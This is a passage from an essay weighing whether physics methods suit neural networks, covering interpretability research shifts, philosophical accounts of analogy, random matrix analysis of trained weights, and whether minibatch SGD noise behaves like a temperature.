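If Cammarata is right, networks are less messy than the comparison with organisms suggests, and some of the mess came from flaws in their design. That would help physicists only a little, because a long list of neurons with one job each is still more like a description of anatomy than an equation of motion.

Two of the teams best known for this work have lowered their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, away from a full account of mechanisms and towards work that is useful within 6 to 18 months. The Anthropic team changed course partly because a full account has proved difficult, and partly because it now has urgent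 work investigating misbehaviour by deployed models. The shift is therefore only modest evidence that networks resist complete explanation.

Attempts to read only part of a network's computation have gone better. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool that uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents halfway through its computation, including the intermediate steps of its reasoning. This is consistent with the paradox of Ringel and colleagues, because the map reads what the network has computed and does not replace the computation.

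### Describing a network and explaining what it does

People who say that networks are like organisms may mean that physics cannot describe networks, or that it can describe them but misses what matters. The first claim is false in general, as the Gaussian limit shows, but it is plausible that no short law gives the full behaviour of a large trained model. The second claim could be true even if physicists had a perfect theory of training. For example, a complete record of the currents in a chess computer would be correct physics but would not explain why the computer sacrificed a bishop.

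The classic source for the second claim is *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) by Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI. He described an artifact as a meeting point between an inner environment (its parts and their arrangement) and an outer environment (the surroundings in which it works). If the inner environment suits the outer one, the artifact serves its purpose, and an observer can predict much of its behaviour from the purpose and the surroundings alone. Similarly, we can explain an Arctic animal's white fur by the fact that it hides the animal in snow, without knowing the chemistry of fur. A bridge in normal use behaves simply as a level surface for traffic, and we learn about the properties of its materials only when it is overloaded.

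By this reasoning, arithmetic is the quickest way to predict how a good language model will complete "two plus two is". The weights matter mainly when the model gets something wrong. A physicist can answer that the equations already include the purpose, because the loss measures success at the task. That answer works to the extent that the loss and the purpose agree. Language models are first trained to predict text, but people want them to be helpful and truthful, and no equation for the loss can show how far these goals coincide.

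Herbert Simon's argument is also limited, because a researcher can use it to work out what a successful network does, but not which networks will succeed or how much data they need. Those questions are about training, and learning mechanics is an attempt to answer them.

### What a physics of networks would have to show

In *Is AI Physical?*, Greenspan recommends the physicist's way of thinking for AI research but lists reasons to be wary of it. Physicists tend to overvalue simplicity, for instance by treating everything as Gaussian, and data from the web and hidden engineering details may not be that simple. Their standards for judging theories may not suit AI either. Physicists can check a new theory by its consistency with an old one, as general relativity has to reduce to Newton's theory where gravity is weak, but Greenspan thinks AI has too few principled limits of this kind. The tricks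 of physics may even work only because the rest of physics supports them.

The caution about Gaussians is warranted for networks that are too deep for their width, but theorists can calculate the error in that case. Greenspan's worry applies more to simplifications whose limits nobody has worked out, and most theories of trained networks still rely on such simplifications.

The word "emergence" can lead to a similar mistake. Ganguli groups the emergence of intelligence from neurons with the emergence of life from molecules and the odd rigidity of glass. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell say that emergence requires a description with fewer variables that can replace the detailed one, the way a liquid can be described by its pressure and flow instead of its molecules. A surprising ability is not enough. They also distinguish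 physical systems, where complex behaviour comes from simple parts, from adaptive systems, which take in structure from a complex environment. Language models are adaptive systems because they learn from an enormous body of human writing.

Some popular evidence does not meet this standard. Olah's 2021 note mentions that basic arithmetic seemed to improve abruptly in language models at about 10 billion weights. A jump in a test score shows that something changed, but it supplies no new variables. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closer to meeting the standard, because changing them changes the answer predictably. But Lindsey and colleagues had to add correction terms wherever their replacement model departed from the original, and they copied the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. Their features therefore cannot yet replace the detailed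 description.

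## The case for judging method by method

Theorists who expect a physics of networks and critics who compare networks to organisms both tend to judge the comparison with physical systems as a whole. A third position is to judge each physics method separately. Each method relies on only a few features of a system, so a researcher only needs to check whether the network has those features. The Gaussian limit, for example, needs wide layers and independent weights but no temperature. Huang and Deng come close to this position when they call for "tractable limits with explicit validity regimes", which means saying where each approximation should work.

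Anyone who takes this position has to explain when a similarity between two systems justifies using a method developed for one on the other. Philosophers of science have debated this for decades, often using examples from physics.

### Which differences matter

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables with two columns, one for a well-understood system (the source) and one for the system under study (the target). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains her scheme with three terms from John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known likenesses, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of source features that the target may or may not share. If the source is a particle in a heat bath and the target is a network in training, the positive analogy includes downhill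 motion with random kicks. The negative analogy includes the origin of the kicks, which in the network come from training examples. A gap between fine and coarse behaviour belongs, for now, to the neutral analogy, because a large network may or may not have one.

A likeness between two things supports a conclusion only if it is relevant to that conclusion, so counting the likenesses and weighing them against the differences fails. Peter Achinstein illustrates this with swans. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

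Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the known similarities and the conclusion, and she ruled out any analogy between things that differ in an essential way. In her example, physicists once treated heat as a fluid that can flow but cannot appear or vanish. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work, which for Hesse made the analogy unacceptable.

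Engineers still calculate the heat flow through a wall with Joseph Fourier's 1822 equation, which treats heat as conserved. The equation works because no heat turns into work inside a wall. In a steam engine some heat does, so the theory that heat is a conserved fluid fails there. This difference between heat and a fluid therefore matters for one calculation but not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point against Hesse that which differences are essential depends on what the analogy is for.

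Paul Bartha's "articulation model" builds this into the procedure. The first step is to spell out the reasoning that leads to the conclusion in the source and list the features it uses. The analogy is worth pursuing unless the target lacks one of those features. According to *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020), the key question is whether a known difference affects an essential part of that reasoning, "potentially blocking transfer to the target".

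### Must the likeness be physical?

Bartha adds a requirement that would be a problem for much of the analogy between networks and physics. He holds that in the empirical sciences, at least one of the similarities behind an analogy must have "known physical significance". Otherwise there is no reason to think that both systems share an underlying physical pattern. But the loss is not a physical energy, and a minibatch contains no heat. Networks and physical systems mostly share the form of their equations.

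Fraser (2022), in *Justifying the use of purely formal analogies in physics*, argues that a shared mathematical form can be enough to justify using a method from one field in another. Her main example is Kenneth Wilson and John Kogut's 1974 application of renormalization methods from the study of magnets to particle physics. A simplified version of their procedure follows.

1. They started from the Ising model of a magnet near its critical temperature, where spins influence one another over ever larger distances. Wilson had recently developed renormalization methods for this problem.
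2. Particle physicists had a mathematical problem of the same type. A quantum field has infinitely many variables, and calculations with it gave infinite answers. Wilson and Kogut placed a simple quantum field on a grid of points in space, which made the calculations manageable.
3. They matched each spin with the value of the field at a grid point. They also matched the correlation between two spins with the field's propagator, which is roughly the probability that a particle travels from one place to another. If one replaces the time t by −it, where i is the square root of −1, these two quantities become equal up to a constant factor.
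4. For the magnet, the method approaches the critical point and repeatedly moves to a larger distance scale. For the field, they translated this into shrinking the grid spacing towards zero and repeatedly changing the energy scale.
5. The procedure gave a theory of a continuous field with finite propagators, which is what they wanted.

According to Fraser, the matched quantities in the magnet and the field theory are not physically alike. One direction of space in the magnet corresponds to time in the field theory, so causes and effects in the magnet do not correspond to causes and effects among particles. The method still worked in field theory because the problem it solved was mathematical.

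Fraser argues that such an analogy makes the new model and the procedure for building it worth taking seriously, but does not confirm that the model describes any actual particles. Only experiments on a particular system can do that. She also warns against using a purely formal analogy to infer physical facts about the target system. A theorist may therefore try Langevin's mathematics on SGD because the equations look alike, but should not conclude from the resemblance that SGD has a temperature.

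One can object that the magnet and the field share a physical property, since both have a scale. Fraser replies that the argument doesn't depend on this, and that researchers now also apply renormalization methods in economics, where a common physical property is hard to imagine.

A harder objection follows from the philosopher John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction*. He argues that some fact about the target must justify an inference, that scientists have to establish this fact by investigation, and that likeness alone is never enough. On this view, Wilson and Kogut succeeded because the correlation and the propagator are mathematically the same quantity after the change of t, and calling this an analogy adds nothing. Network theorists seldom have such an identity. The equation for SGD only resembles Langevin's, so we can infer little about their chances from the success in particle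 physics.

Even if this objection is right about what makes a method reliable, it doesn't explain how researchers should choose what to try. Bartha points out that they often need a reason to investigate an idea before they know any fact that would justify relying on it. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared the light of hydrogen to the notes of a tuning fork and looked for whole-number ratios between the light's frequencies. The idea failed, but it was sensible to test. Fraser's argument is about this early stage, so, as she notes, her example probably falls outside Norton's account. A resemblance between equations can therefore justify trying a method on a network, but researchers need facts about the network to justify trusting the result.

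Norton's example of the Reynolds analogy shows how this works in engineering. A gas flowing through a pipe loses momentum to the walls by friction and also loses heat to them. If the same mechanism carries both, then f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St the rate of heat transfer. The equation is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers decided when to rely on it by measuring both numbers, not by comparing heat with momentum in general. They found that it fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids but holds roughly for turbulent gases.

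### A test in three steps

These arguments suggest a test for any physics method that someone wants to use on a network.

1. State the premises that the method needs for the particular conclusion in question.
2. Measure whether they hold in the network, in the layer and at the stage of training that matter.
3. If a premise fails, find out whether a weaker one would do, perhaps for fewer conclusions.

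A difference between networks and physical systems is a blocking difference for a method if it makes a premise of that method false and there is no known repair. The same difference can block one method but not another, and it stops blocking a method once someone finds a repair. When a premise fails, the method's conclusion may still be true, but the method no longer gives a reason to believe it.

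### Random matrices before training

Random matrix theory is a good test case for this approach because its premises are short and anyone with the weights can check them. Physicists developed much of it to describe the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei, whose exact forces were too complicated to work out. They replaced the unknown matrix of forces with a random one and studied the properties that almost all such matrices share.

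A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. The amounts of stretching are its singular values, and the directions are its singular vectors. In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how the singular values of a large random matrix spread out. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, list the premises: the entries are independent, they all follow the same distribution with mean zero and a finite variance σ², and the matrix is very large. If it has n rows and m columns, with m no larger than n, the singular values then lie between

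σ√n (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n (1 + √(m/n)).

Before training, a wide network satisfies all of these conditions by construction. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, checked this on a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each. For a 512-by-512 matrix whose entries have variance 1/512, the formula gives singular values between 0 and 2. The measured singular values followed the predicted distribution without any adjustment.

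### What changes after training

The researchers then trained the network to sort small photographs into ten categories, until it classified every training image correctly (and about 55 per cent of new ones). Most of the singular values still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve, but only after the researchers adjusted its edge and variance to fit. Some values now lay well above the random range. Training had made the weights depend on one another, so the exact formula, which assumes independent weights, no longer held.

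A finer prediction, that neighbouring singular values are rarely very close together, survived testing on trained networks. In a random matrix, if s is the gap between two neighbouring singular values in units of the average gap, its probability density is close to (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4). Under this law, fewer than 1 per cent of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with nearly 10 per cent for points placed independently at random on a line. Thamm and colleagues tested the law on fully trained layers from several networks, including the large image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19, and could not reject it in any of them at the usual 5 per cent level. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) also describes this kind of spacing as a robust finding.

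The law still holds because it requires much weaker conditions than independent entries. Very different kinds of random matrix have the same distribution of spacings, so physicists call it universal. A match therefore reveals little about what a network has learned. Thamm and colleagues showed this by training the same network in three ways, ranging from the lazy regime, in which the weights barely change, to the rich regime. The spacings in the second hidden layer fitted the law every time, although other measurements differed.

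| Training | Accuracy on new images | Singular values | Singular vectors that do not look random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 50.4% | Almost unchanged | None |
| Typical | 55.2% | Some above the random range | Those with the largest values |
| Rich | 52.7% | More above the random range | Those with the largest and the smallest values |

### Where the learned information is

Researchers mostly want to use random matrix theory to separate what a network has learned from what is left of its random start. They assume that values outside the range expected from randomness come from learning, and that values inside it are noise. The first assumption has held up better than the second.

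A pattern that training adds to a random matrix produces an outlier only if it is strong enough. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this threshold, the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, for a signal in noisy data. For the 512-by-512 matrix above, one added pattern of strength s gives a singular value of about s + 1/s if s is greater than 1, and no outlier otherwise. A pattern of strength 3 gives a singular value of about 3.33, well outside the range from 0 to 2, but a pattern of strength 0.9 can't be seen in the singular values.

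The lazy network in the table is an example. Its second hidden layer looked random, yet when the researchers reset that layer to its starting weights, accuracy fell from 50.4 to 42.3 per cent. They got around this by subtracting the starting weights and analysing only the change, which consisted of a random part and a few strong patterns. This requires a copy of the starting weights, which the developers of a published model may not have released.

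Suppose a network learns to imitate a second network whose weights are random, and succeeds perfectly. Its weights then look entirely random, as Thamm and colleagues point out, although they contain everything it has learned. Subtracting the starting weights does not help, because the difference between two independent random matrices is also random. A method that finds learned information by its departure from randomness needs training to leave patterns that stand out from noise. This task leaves none, so the difference is a blocking one for that method. The method is easier to apply to networks trained on photographs, because the rules for telling photographs apart seem to fit into a few strong patterns.

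In later work on the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, Staats and colleagues found learned information among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. This called for a further correction, because the 2022 experiments had suggested that most of what a network learns is in its largest singular values. The team compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary. In one BERT matrix with 768 input directions, the overlap was above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, compared with a best match of roughly 0.12 expected by chance. The overlap was much lower within the random range.

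Removing the small singular values also made the models worse at predicting text, and the damage was greater after fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. So someone who compresses a fine-tuned model by deleting its smallest singular values as noise may delete part of what it learned in fine-tuning. The error was to look only above the upper edge of the random range. Many of the small values lay below the lower edge, so applying the theory at both edges would have shown that they were not random.

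The matrices in a language model also differ from one another. Those that compute queries, which help determine which earlier words the model attends to, departed strongly from the random prediction in all three models, while those that process the output of the attention step stayed close to it. A researcher therefore has to check the premises for each matrix separately.

### Repairing the theory for heavy tails

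Many well-trained networks have more than a few outliers. The largest singular values of their weights trail off gradually in a heavy tail, whereas the Marchenko–Pastur curve stops at a sharp edge. Huang and Deng report that the bulk of the spectrum of the loss curvature also has a heavier tail than the formula predicts. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed that the tail in the weights follows a power law, with the density of the squared singular values λ falling as λ^(−α). *Diffract* (2026) gives a range of 1.5 to 5 for the exponent α and notes that smaller values tend to go with better models.

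Thamm and colleagues agree that the tails are heavy but doubt that they follow a power law. They tested the power law on eight layers and rejected it in six, in some cases because a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted better. On their evidence, α is useful for comparing spectra but is not a real property of the tail. Their results also weaken the case for one possible fix, modeling trained weights as a random matrix whose individual entries have heavy tails.

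A newer repair, in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), drops a different assumption. It uses a generalized Marchenko–Pastur law that produces heavy-tailed spectra even when the individual weights have no heavy tails. The original theorem rules this out for large matrices with independent, identically distributed entries of finite variance, so the tail has to come from the structure that training creates among the weights.

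They also derive a score for a trained network, which they call a free energy. It measures how well the network's learned features account for the training data, averaged over possible weights in the last layer. Under their assumptions, it can be calculated from the last layer's actual weights alone, without any data. With the best setting of its one free parameter, the score is a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the weight matrix's squared singular values. This ratio is 1 if the values are all equal and grows as they become more uneven. The score predicted accuracy well among image classifiers and within two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5.

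The derivation assumes that the last layer fits the training targets exactly, with the smallest possible weights. That is reasonable for large image classifiers, which often reach almost zero loss. But Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that large language models often have too few weights for their data and do not reach zero loss. The score still works for those models, but the derivation does not yet explain why.

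## Is minibatch noise a temperature?

Huang and Deng list SGD noise as an effective temperature in their dictionary, but they warn that training need not follow a Gibbs distribution, because the noise differs between directions and changes with the weights. This matters much less to someone who only wants a measure of how noisy training is than to someone who wants a formula for the probability of every set of weights.

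### From a training step to a temperature

Each step of SGD moves the weights by −η∇L plus a random error with covariance η²C/B. To compare this with the Langevin equation, count each step as a time η, so that one unit of time contains 1/η steps. Over that time the downhill parts add up to about −∇L. The errors are independent from step to step, so their covariances add up to (1/η) × η²C/B = ηC/B. For small steps, SGD therefore behaves roughly like

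dθ/dt = −∇L + √(ηC/B) ξ(t).

In a heat bath, the kicks add a variance of 2T per unit of time in every direction. SGD noise does the same if C is σ² times the identity matrix, which means that the gradient varies between examples by the same amount in every direction. Then 2T = ησ²/B, or

T = ησ²/(2B).

If σ² is also the same everywhere, the weights eventually follow the Gibbs distribution exp(−L/T). With η = 0.1, B = 32 and σ² = 1, T is about 0.0016, in units of the loss.

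Such a temperature would let theorists calculate which minimum the weights are most likely to be near, as Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues show in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017). With a single weight, the probability of being near a minimum is proportional to exp(−L/T)/√H, where L is the loss at the minimum, H is the curvature there and T is the temperature. Suppose a flat minimum has curvature 1, and a sharp one has curvature 100 and a loss lower by 0.005. At T = 0.0016, the weight is about 2.3 times as likely to be near the sharp minimum. Doubling the learning rate doubles T and makes the flat minimum about twice as likely as the sharp one. Many researchers believe that flat minima give better results on new examples, so this would explain why noisier training often helps. That belief needs qualifying, because rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing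 the network's function. Jastrzębski and colleagues call the assumptions behind this calculation too restrictive for practical training, partly because the weights may take exponentially long to reach equilibrium.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, use a weaker set of assumptions, which apply only near a minimum:

1. The noise is Gaussian, because each minibatch gradient averages many examples.
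2. C stays roughly constant over the region where the weights move.
3. The steps are small enough for the continuous equation to replace them.
4. The loss is a bowl, with positive curvature in every direction.

The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution. In a direction with curvature H and noise C, its variance is ηC/(2BH). The listed assumptions don't require C to be equal in all directions, and the distribution is the Gibbs distribution of the loss only if it is. Mandt and colleagues add that the early part of training often violates the assumptions.

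### Changing the learning rate and batch size together

The continuous equation depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Each pass through the data then has half as many steps, each twice as large, so the loss should fall by the same amount per pass. Engineers use this as the linear scaling rule, raising the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. The rule is useful because they can split a large minibatch among many processors.

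Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the rule on VGG11, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In one run the batch size cycled between 128 and 640 at a learning rate of 0.005. In another the learning rate cycled between 0.001 and 0.005 at a batch size of 128, so η/B covered the same range. The two runs had nearly the same learning curves. When the team increased the batch size from 50, scaling the learning rate with B matched the learning curve for batches of 50 better than scaling it with √B.

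Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a related pattern in a shallow network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. At a fixed learning rate, accuracy on new digits peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over a hundredfold range, as expected if the network does best at a particular noise level.

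These results support the continuous equation, but they provide little evidence about whether minibatch noise is a temperature. The ratio η/B appears in the equation whatever C looks like, so the scaling rule would hold equally well if the noise were a thousand times stronger in one direction than in another.

### Where the scaling rule breaks

The rule fails for very large batches. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, worked out when. Simulating the continuous equation directly would take far too much computation, because it requires the full gradient and noise covariance at many tiny steps. Their method instead divides the learning rate by a number l and combines the gradients g₁ and g₂ of two minibatches into

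½(1 + √(2l − 1)) g₁ + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) g₂.

The two coefficients add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, while their squares add up to l, so the noise covariance is l times as large. The smaller steps offset the larger noise, so ηC/B stays the same. The method is ordinary SGD at l = 1 and approaches the continuous equation as l grows.

On CIFAR-10, with B = 128 and η = 0.8, an image classifier's accuracy hardly changed as l increased. At B = 1,024 and η = 6.4, which has the same ratio, the simulation settled on a different curve from SGD's. Li and colleagues had predicted a failure at this batch size from measurements at smaller ones. Under their criterion, the rule fails once the batch size grows by a factor of more than about 2(1 + N/G), where N is the total variance of the minibatch gradient and G is the squared length of the true gradient. If the noise variance is five times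 the squared gradient, for instance, the rule should fail beyond a twelvefold increase. The proof covers networks with normalization layers, whose output stays the same when all the weights grow by the same factor.

So the rule works while noise dominates each step and fails when the downhill pull becomes comparable to the noise. Li and colleagues also constructed an example in which the rule holds at every batch size even though the continuous equation is always wrong. A successful test of the rule is therefore only indirect evidence for the equation.

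Other optimizers need different scaling rules. Adam, a popular choice for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. When noise dominates, this size is proportional to 1/√B, so the division cancels the effect of B on the noise and multiplies the downhill part by √B. The ratio η/√B must therefore stay fixed, which is the square-root rule that *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) recommends. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns against naively deriving or using the stochastic differential equations (SDEs) behind such rules.

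### Noise that differs between directions

Linear regression shows why real gradient noise is unlikely to be equal in all directions. Suppose a model predicts θ·x for an input x and has loss ½r², where r is its error on that example. The gradient for the example is rx, and the curvature H is the average of xxᵀ over all examples. At the minimum, the gradient covariance C is the average of r²xxᵀ. If the size of the error is unrelated to the input, C equals H times the average of r². Inputs that vary a lot in some direction make both the curvature and the noise large in that direction.

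Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) found by experiment that C is also roughly proportional to H in deep networks. Luo and Wang (2020) concluded in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* that relations derived from C = H may not hold beyond the special case that Jastrzębski and colleagues considered. They also concluded that a more general relation, which treats C and H as separate factors, fits better.

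If C equals H, the curvature cancels out of the variance ηC/(2BH), leaving η/(2B) in every direction. The table compares this variance with that of a true heat bath at the same T, for η = 0.1 and B = 32.

| | Variance, heat bath | Mean energy, heat bath | Variance, C = H | Mean energy, C = H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 10 | 0.00016 | 0.00078 | 0.0016 | 0.0078 |
| H = 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.00078 | 0.0016 | 0.000078 |

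In the heat bath, the steep and shallow directions have the same average energy, but under SGD the steep direction has 100 times as much as the shallow one. Someone who inferred a temperature from the variance in the steep direction would therefore overestimate the variance in the shallow direction by a factor of 100.

In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) measured an even larger departure. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on handwritten digits until the loss was low and nearly steady. They then tracked the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for ten more passes through the data and found the directions in which these weights moved most. The weights drifted steadily in one direction and wandered at random in the others. They defined the flatness F of each direction as the width of the region where the loss stays below about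 2.7 times its lowest value.

The network's weights fluctuated most in the sharpest directions, the reverse of a thermal system. Doubling the flatness F of a direction divided the variance along it by about 16, whereas in a heat bath it would multiply the variance by four.

Part of the explanation is that the flat directions had not had time to settle. Until they do, the variance is roughly the noise rate ηC/B multiplied by the time. If C is proportional to H, this variance is smaller in flatter directions, and doubling F divides it by four. Feng and Tu's theory gives this factor of four, and they attribute the rest of the measured effect to their approximations. Minibatch noise still differs from heat over short times, because a heat bath would initially spread the weights equally in all directions, not less in the flatter ones.

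In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) started 50 training runs from the same point in a small language model with 6.6 million weights, and measured how far the runs spread along its 20 sharpest directions. The variance levelled off at about the same value in all 20 directions, and this value was proportional to the learning rate, as expected if C = H. In a smaller model, where they could calculate every direction, the runs kept spreading along the nearly flat ones for as long as they were observed. A particle in a heat bath also wanders indefinitely along a flat direction, so this last result isn't peculiar to SGD.

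Multiplying the gradient at every step by the inverse of the gradient noise covariance C can, in principle, correct for unequal noise near a minimum. The downhill pull becomes −C⁻¹∇L, and the noise covariance per unit of time becomes ηC⁻¹/B. Because the same matrix now appears in both, as friction does in a liquid, the weights again settle into a Gibbs distribution, with T = η/(2B). Mandt and colleagues derive C⁻¹ as the best choice for this purpose. But with a million weights C has 10¹² entries, so researchers often keep only its diagonal. The correction also still assumes that C is constant.

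### Noise that fades as the loss falls

C is not constant over large distances. In the regression example, C is H times the average of r², which is twice the loss, so the noise weakens as the loss falls. If the model can fit every example exactly, the noise disappears at the minimum. Take two examples with losses ½(θ − 2)² and (3/2)(θ − 2)². Their gradients differ by 2(θ − 2), which is zero at θ = 2, so even SGD with one example per step stops there.

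*Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) reports that, in the networks measured, the noise strength near a minimum was proportional to the loss. A heat bath with this property would cool whenever the particle moved downhill.

A temperature that varies with the loss changes the form of the stationary distribution. Suppose there is one weight, the minimum loss is above zero, and the local temperature is a constant a times the loss L. If the downhill flow of probability cancels the spreading caused by the noise, the stationary probability density p is proportional to L^−(1 + 1/a), a power of the loss instead of an exponential. With a = ½, p falls as 1/L³, so the density where the loss is ten times its minimum is a thousandth of the density at the minimum. With a heat bath fixed at the temperature of the minimum, the ratio would be about 1 in 66 million. Training noise can therefore produce far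 more large excursions than a fixed-temperature formula would give, even if the noise at every step is Gaussian.

The same change affects how easily the weights leave a minimum. In a heat bath, the escape rate depends on the difference in energy between the minimum and the top of the barrier. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* derives an equation in which the logarithm of the loss replaces the loss, so the rate depends on the ratio of the loss at the top of the barrier to the loss at the minimum. If other factors are equal, going from a minimum with a loss of 0.01 over a barrier with a loss of 0.02 is then as hard as going from a minimum with a loss of 1 over a barrier with a loss of 2.

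Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, treat the case of many weights. They find that SGD minimizes an "effective potential", which matches the loss only if the noise is constant and equal in all directions. Their formula requires that no probability currents circulate, but the noise may not meet this condition. In their experiments on two image classifiers, minima still became flatter as η/B rose. Higher noise therefore does seem to favor flat minima, but the Gibbs formula with the loss as energy can't give the size of the effect.

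### Steps of finite size

Ignashin and colleagues also ask what the continuous equation leaves out. In their example, each minibatch has a loss Gθ + ½Hθ², where G and H vary at random from one minibatch to the next. G has mean zero and variance d, and H has mean λ and variance Γ. A step of SGD turns θ into (1 − ηH)θ − ηG. The variance of θ after the step is therefore

(1 − 2ηλ + η²λ² + η²Γ) × (old variance) + η²d.

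Let λ = 1, η = 1 and Γ = 1.5. Each step multiplies the old variance by 1 − 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, so the variance diverges. Starting from zero, it exceeds 100d after ten steps. The Langevin equation predicts that the variance settles at ηd/(2λ − ηΓ) = 2d. This is wrong because the equation omits the term η²λ², which comes from the distance the weight travels downhill in a single step.

The example uses a step so large that, on average, it takes the weight all the way to the minimum. With η = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, SGD settles at a variance of 0.057d and the Langevin equation predicts 0.054d, an error of about 5 per cent. The equation's accuracy depends on ηλ, which is tiny in most directions of a large network but can be of order 1 in the sharpest ones, particularly at the edge of stability, where the largest curvature is near 2/η. In the 6.6-million-weight language model, the Langevin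 equation underestimated the variance in the sharp directions, and the error grew with the learning rate.

This failure is the easiest to repair. Adding the square of the average gradient to the noise term gives a modified Langevin equation that has the right variance in the example and diverges when SGD does. But this makes the noise depend on position, so it is even less like a fixed temperature.

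### Occasional very large kicks

The kicks from a heat bath are Gaussian because each one is the sum of a huge number of molecular collisions. In 2019 Umut Simsekli and coauthors argued that minibatch noise is instead heavy-tailed, with occasional enormous kicks. They modeled it with alpha-stable distributions, which all have infinite variance except the Gaussian. With infinite variance, a temperature proportional to the variance would make no sense.

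Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021) reply in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* that the noise has finite variance, and they prove this for common networks under mild assumptions about the data. They think the apparent heavy tails come from minibatches too small for the central limit theorem to take full effect. The upper bound on the noise's departure from a Gaussian shrinks at least as fast as 1/√B, where B is the minibatch size. Li and colleagues add that the original measurement method could classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian.

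*Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* supports the heavy-tailed description with experiments on several datasets and types of model, in which an alpha-stable distribution fitted the noise better. It also finds that the noise has different properties for different weights.

The noise cannot literally have infinite variance for a fixed training set, because at any given weights there are only finitely many possible minibatches. The two sides have not settled whether a heavy-tailed formula might still describe the noise in practice better than a Gaussian does, but the tails may not affect the result much. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 125, then replaced the minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. Accuracy on new images was 89.4 per cent with the original noise and 89.3 per cent with the Gaussian noise, so in that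 experiment matching the covariance was enough to preserve accuracy.

### The ratio of fluctuation to response

The strictest test of a temperature compares a system's random fluctuations with its response to a force. A small constant force f shifts the average position of a particle in a bowl of curvature H by f/H. In a heat bath, the particle's variance is T/H, so dividing the variance by the shift per unit of force gives T, whatever the curvature. For SGD with C = H, this ratio is ηH/(2B), which depends on the curvature. In the earlier table it is 0.016 in the steep direction and 0.00016 in the shallow one, so SGD fails the test near such a minimum.

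Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, applied a time-dependent version of the test to a single-layer network trained to separate two overlapping clouds of random points. They used equations from statistical physics that are exact for SGD when the numbers of weights and examples are both very large. They calculated how strongly the weights at one time resemble those at a later time, and how much a small push to the weights at the earlier time changes the later weights. In equilibrium, a plot of the accumulated response against the resemblance is a straight line with slope −1/T.

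When the network had too few weights to classify every training point correctly, the plot was essentially straight, so one effective temperature described the jitter and the response over both short and long times. Mignacco and Urbani still call this state non-equilibrium. When the network could fit all the points, training stopped at a solution and the effective temperature went to zero, as expected for noise that fades with the loss.

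This is the best evidence for a single temperature in SGD, but it comes from a favourable case. The points in each cloud vary equally in all directions, and the measurement averages over all the weights, so it could miss the differences between steep and shallow directions that Feng and Tu found in a real network.

The effective temperature also doesn't follow the simple formula T = ησ²/(2B). It rose with the learning rate but was highest at intermediate batch sizes, whereas the formula's T always falls as B grows. The model's setup probably explains much of this. Each example joins a minibatch with probability b, and each step sums the gradients of the chosen examples without dividing by their number. The variance from each choice is then proportional to b(1 − b), which is largest when b is one half.

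### Does the noise affect what a network learns?

Minibatch noise can make a large difference to image classifiers that pass over the same data many times, so its resemblance to heat matters beyond theory. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, training on the full gradient without noise gave 75.5 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with about 89 per cent with either kind of noise. But all three runs used the same learning rate, which may have suited full-batch training poorly and caused part of the gap.

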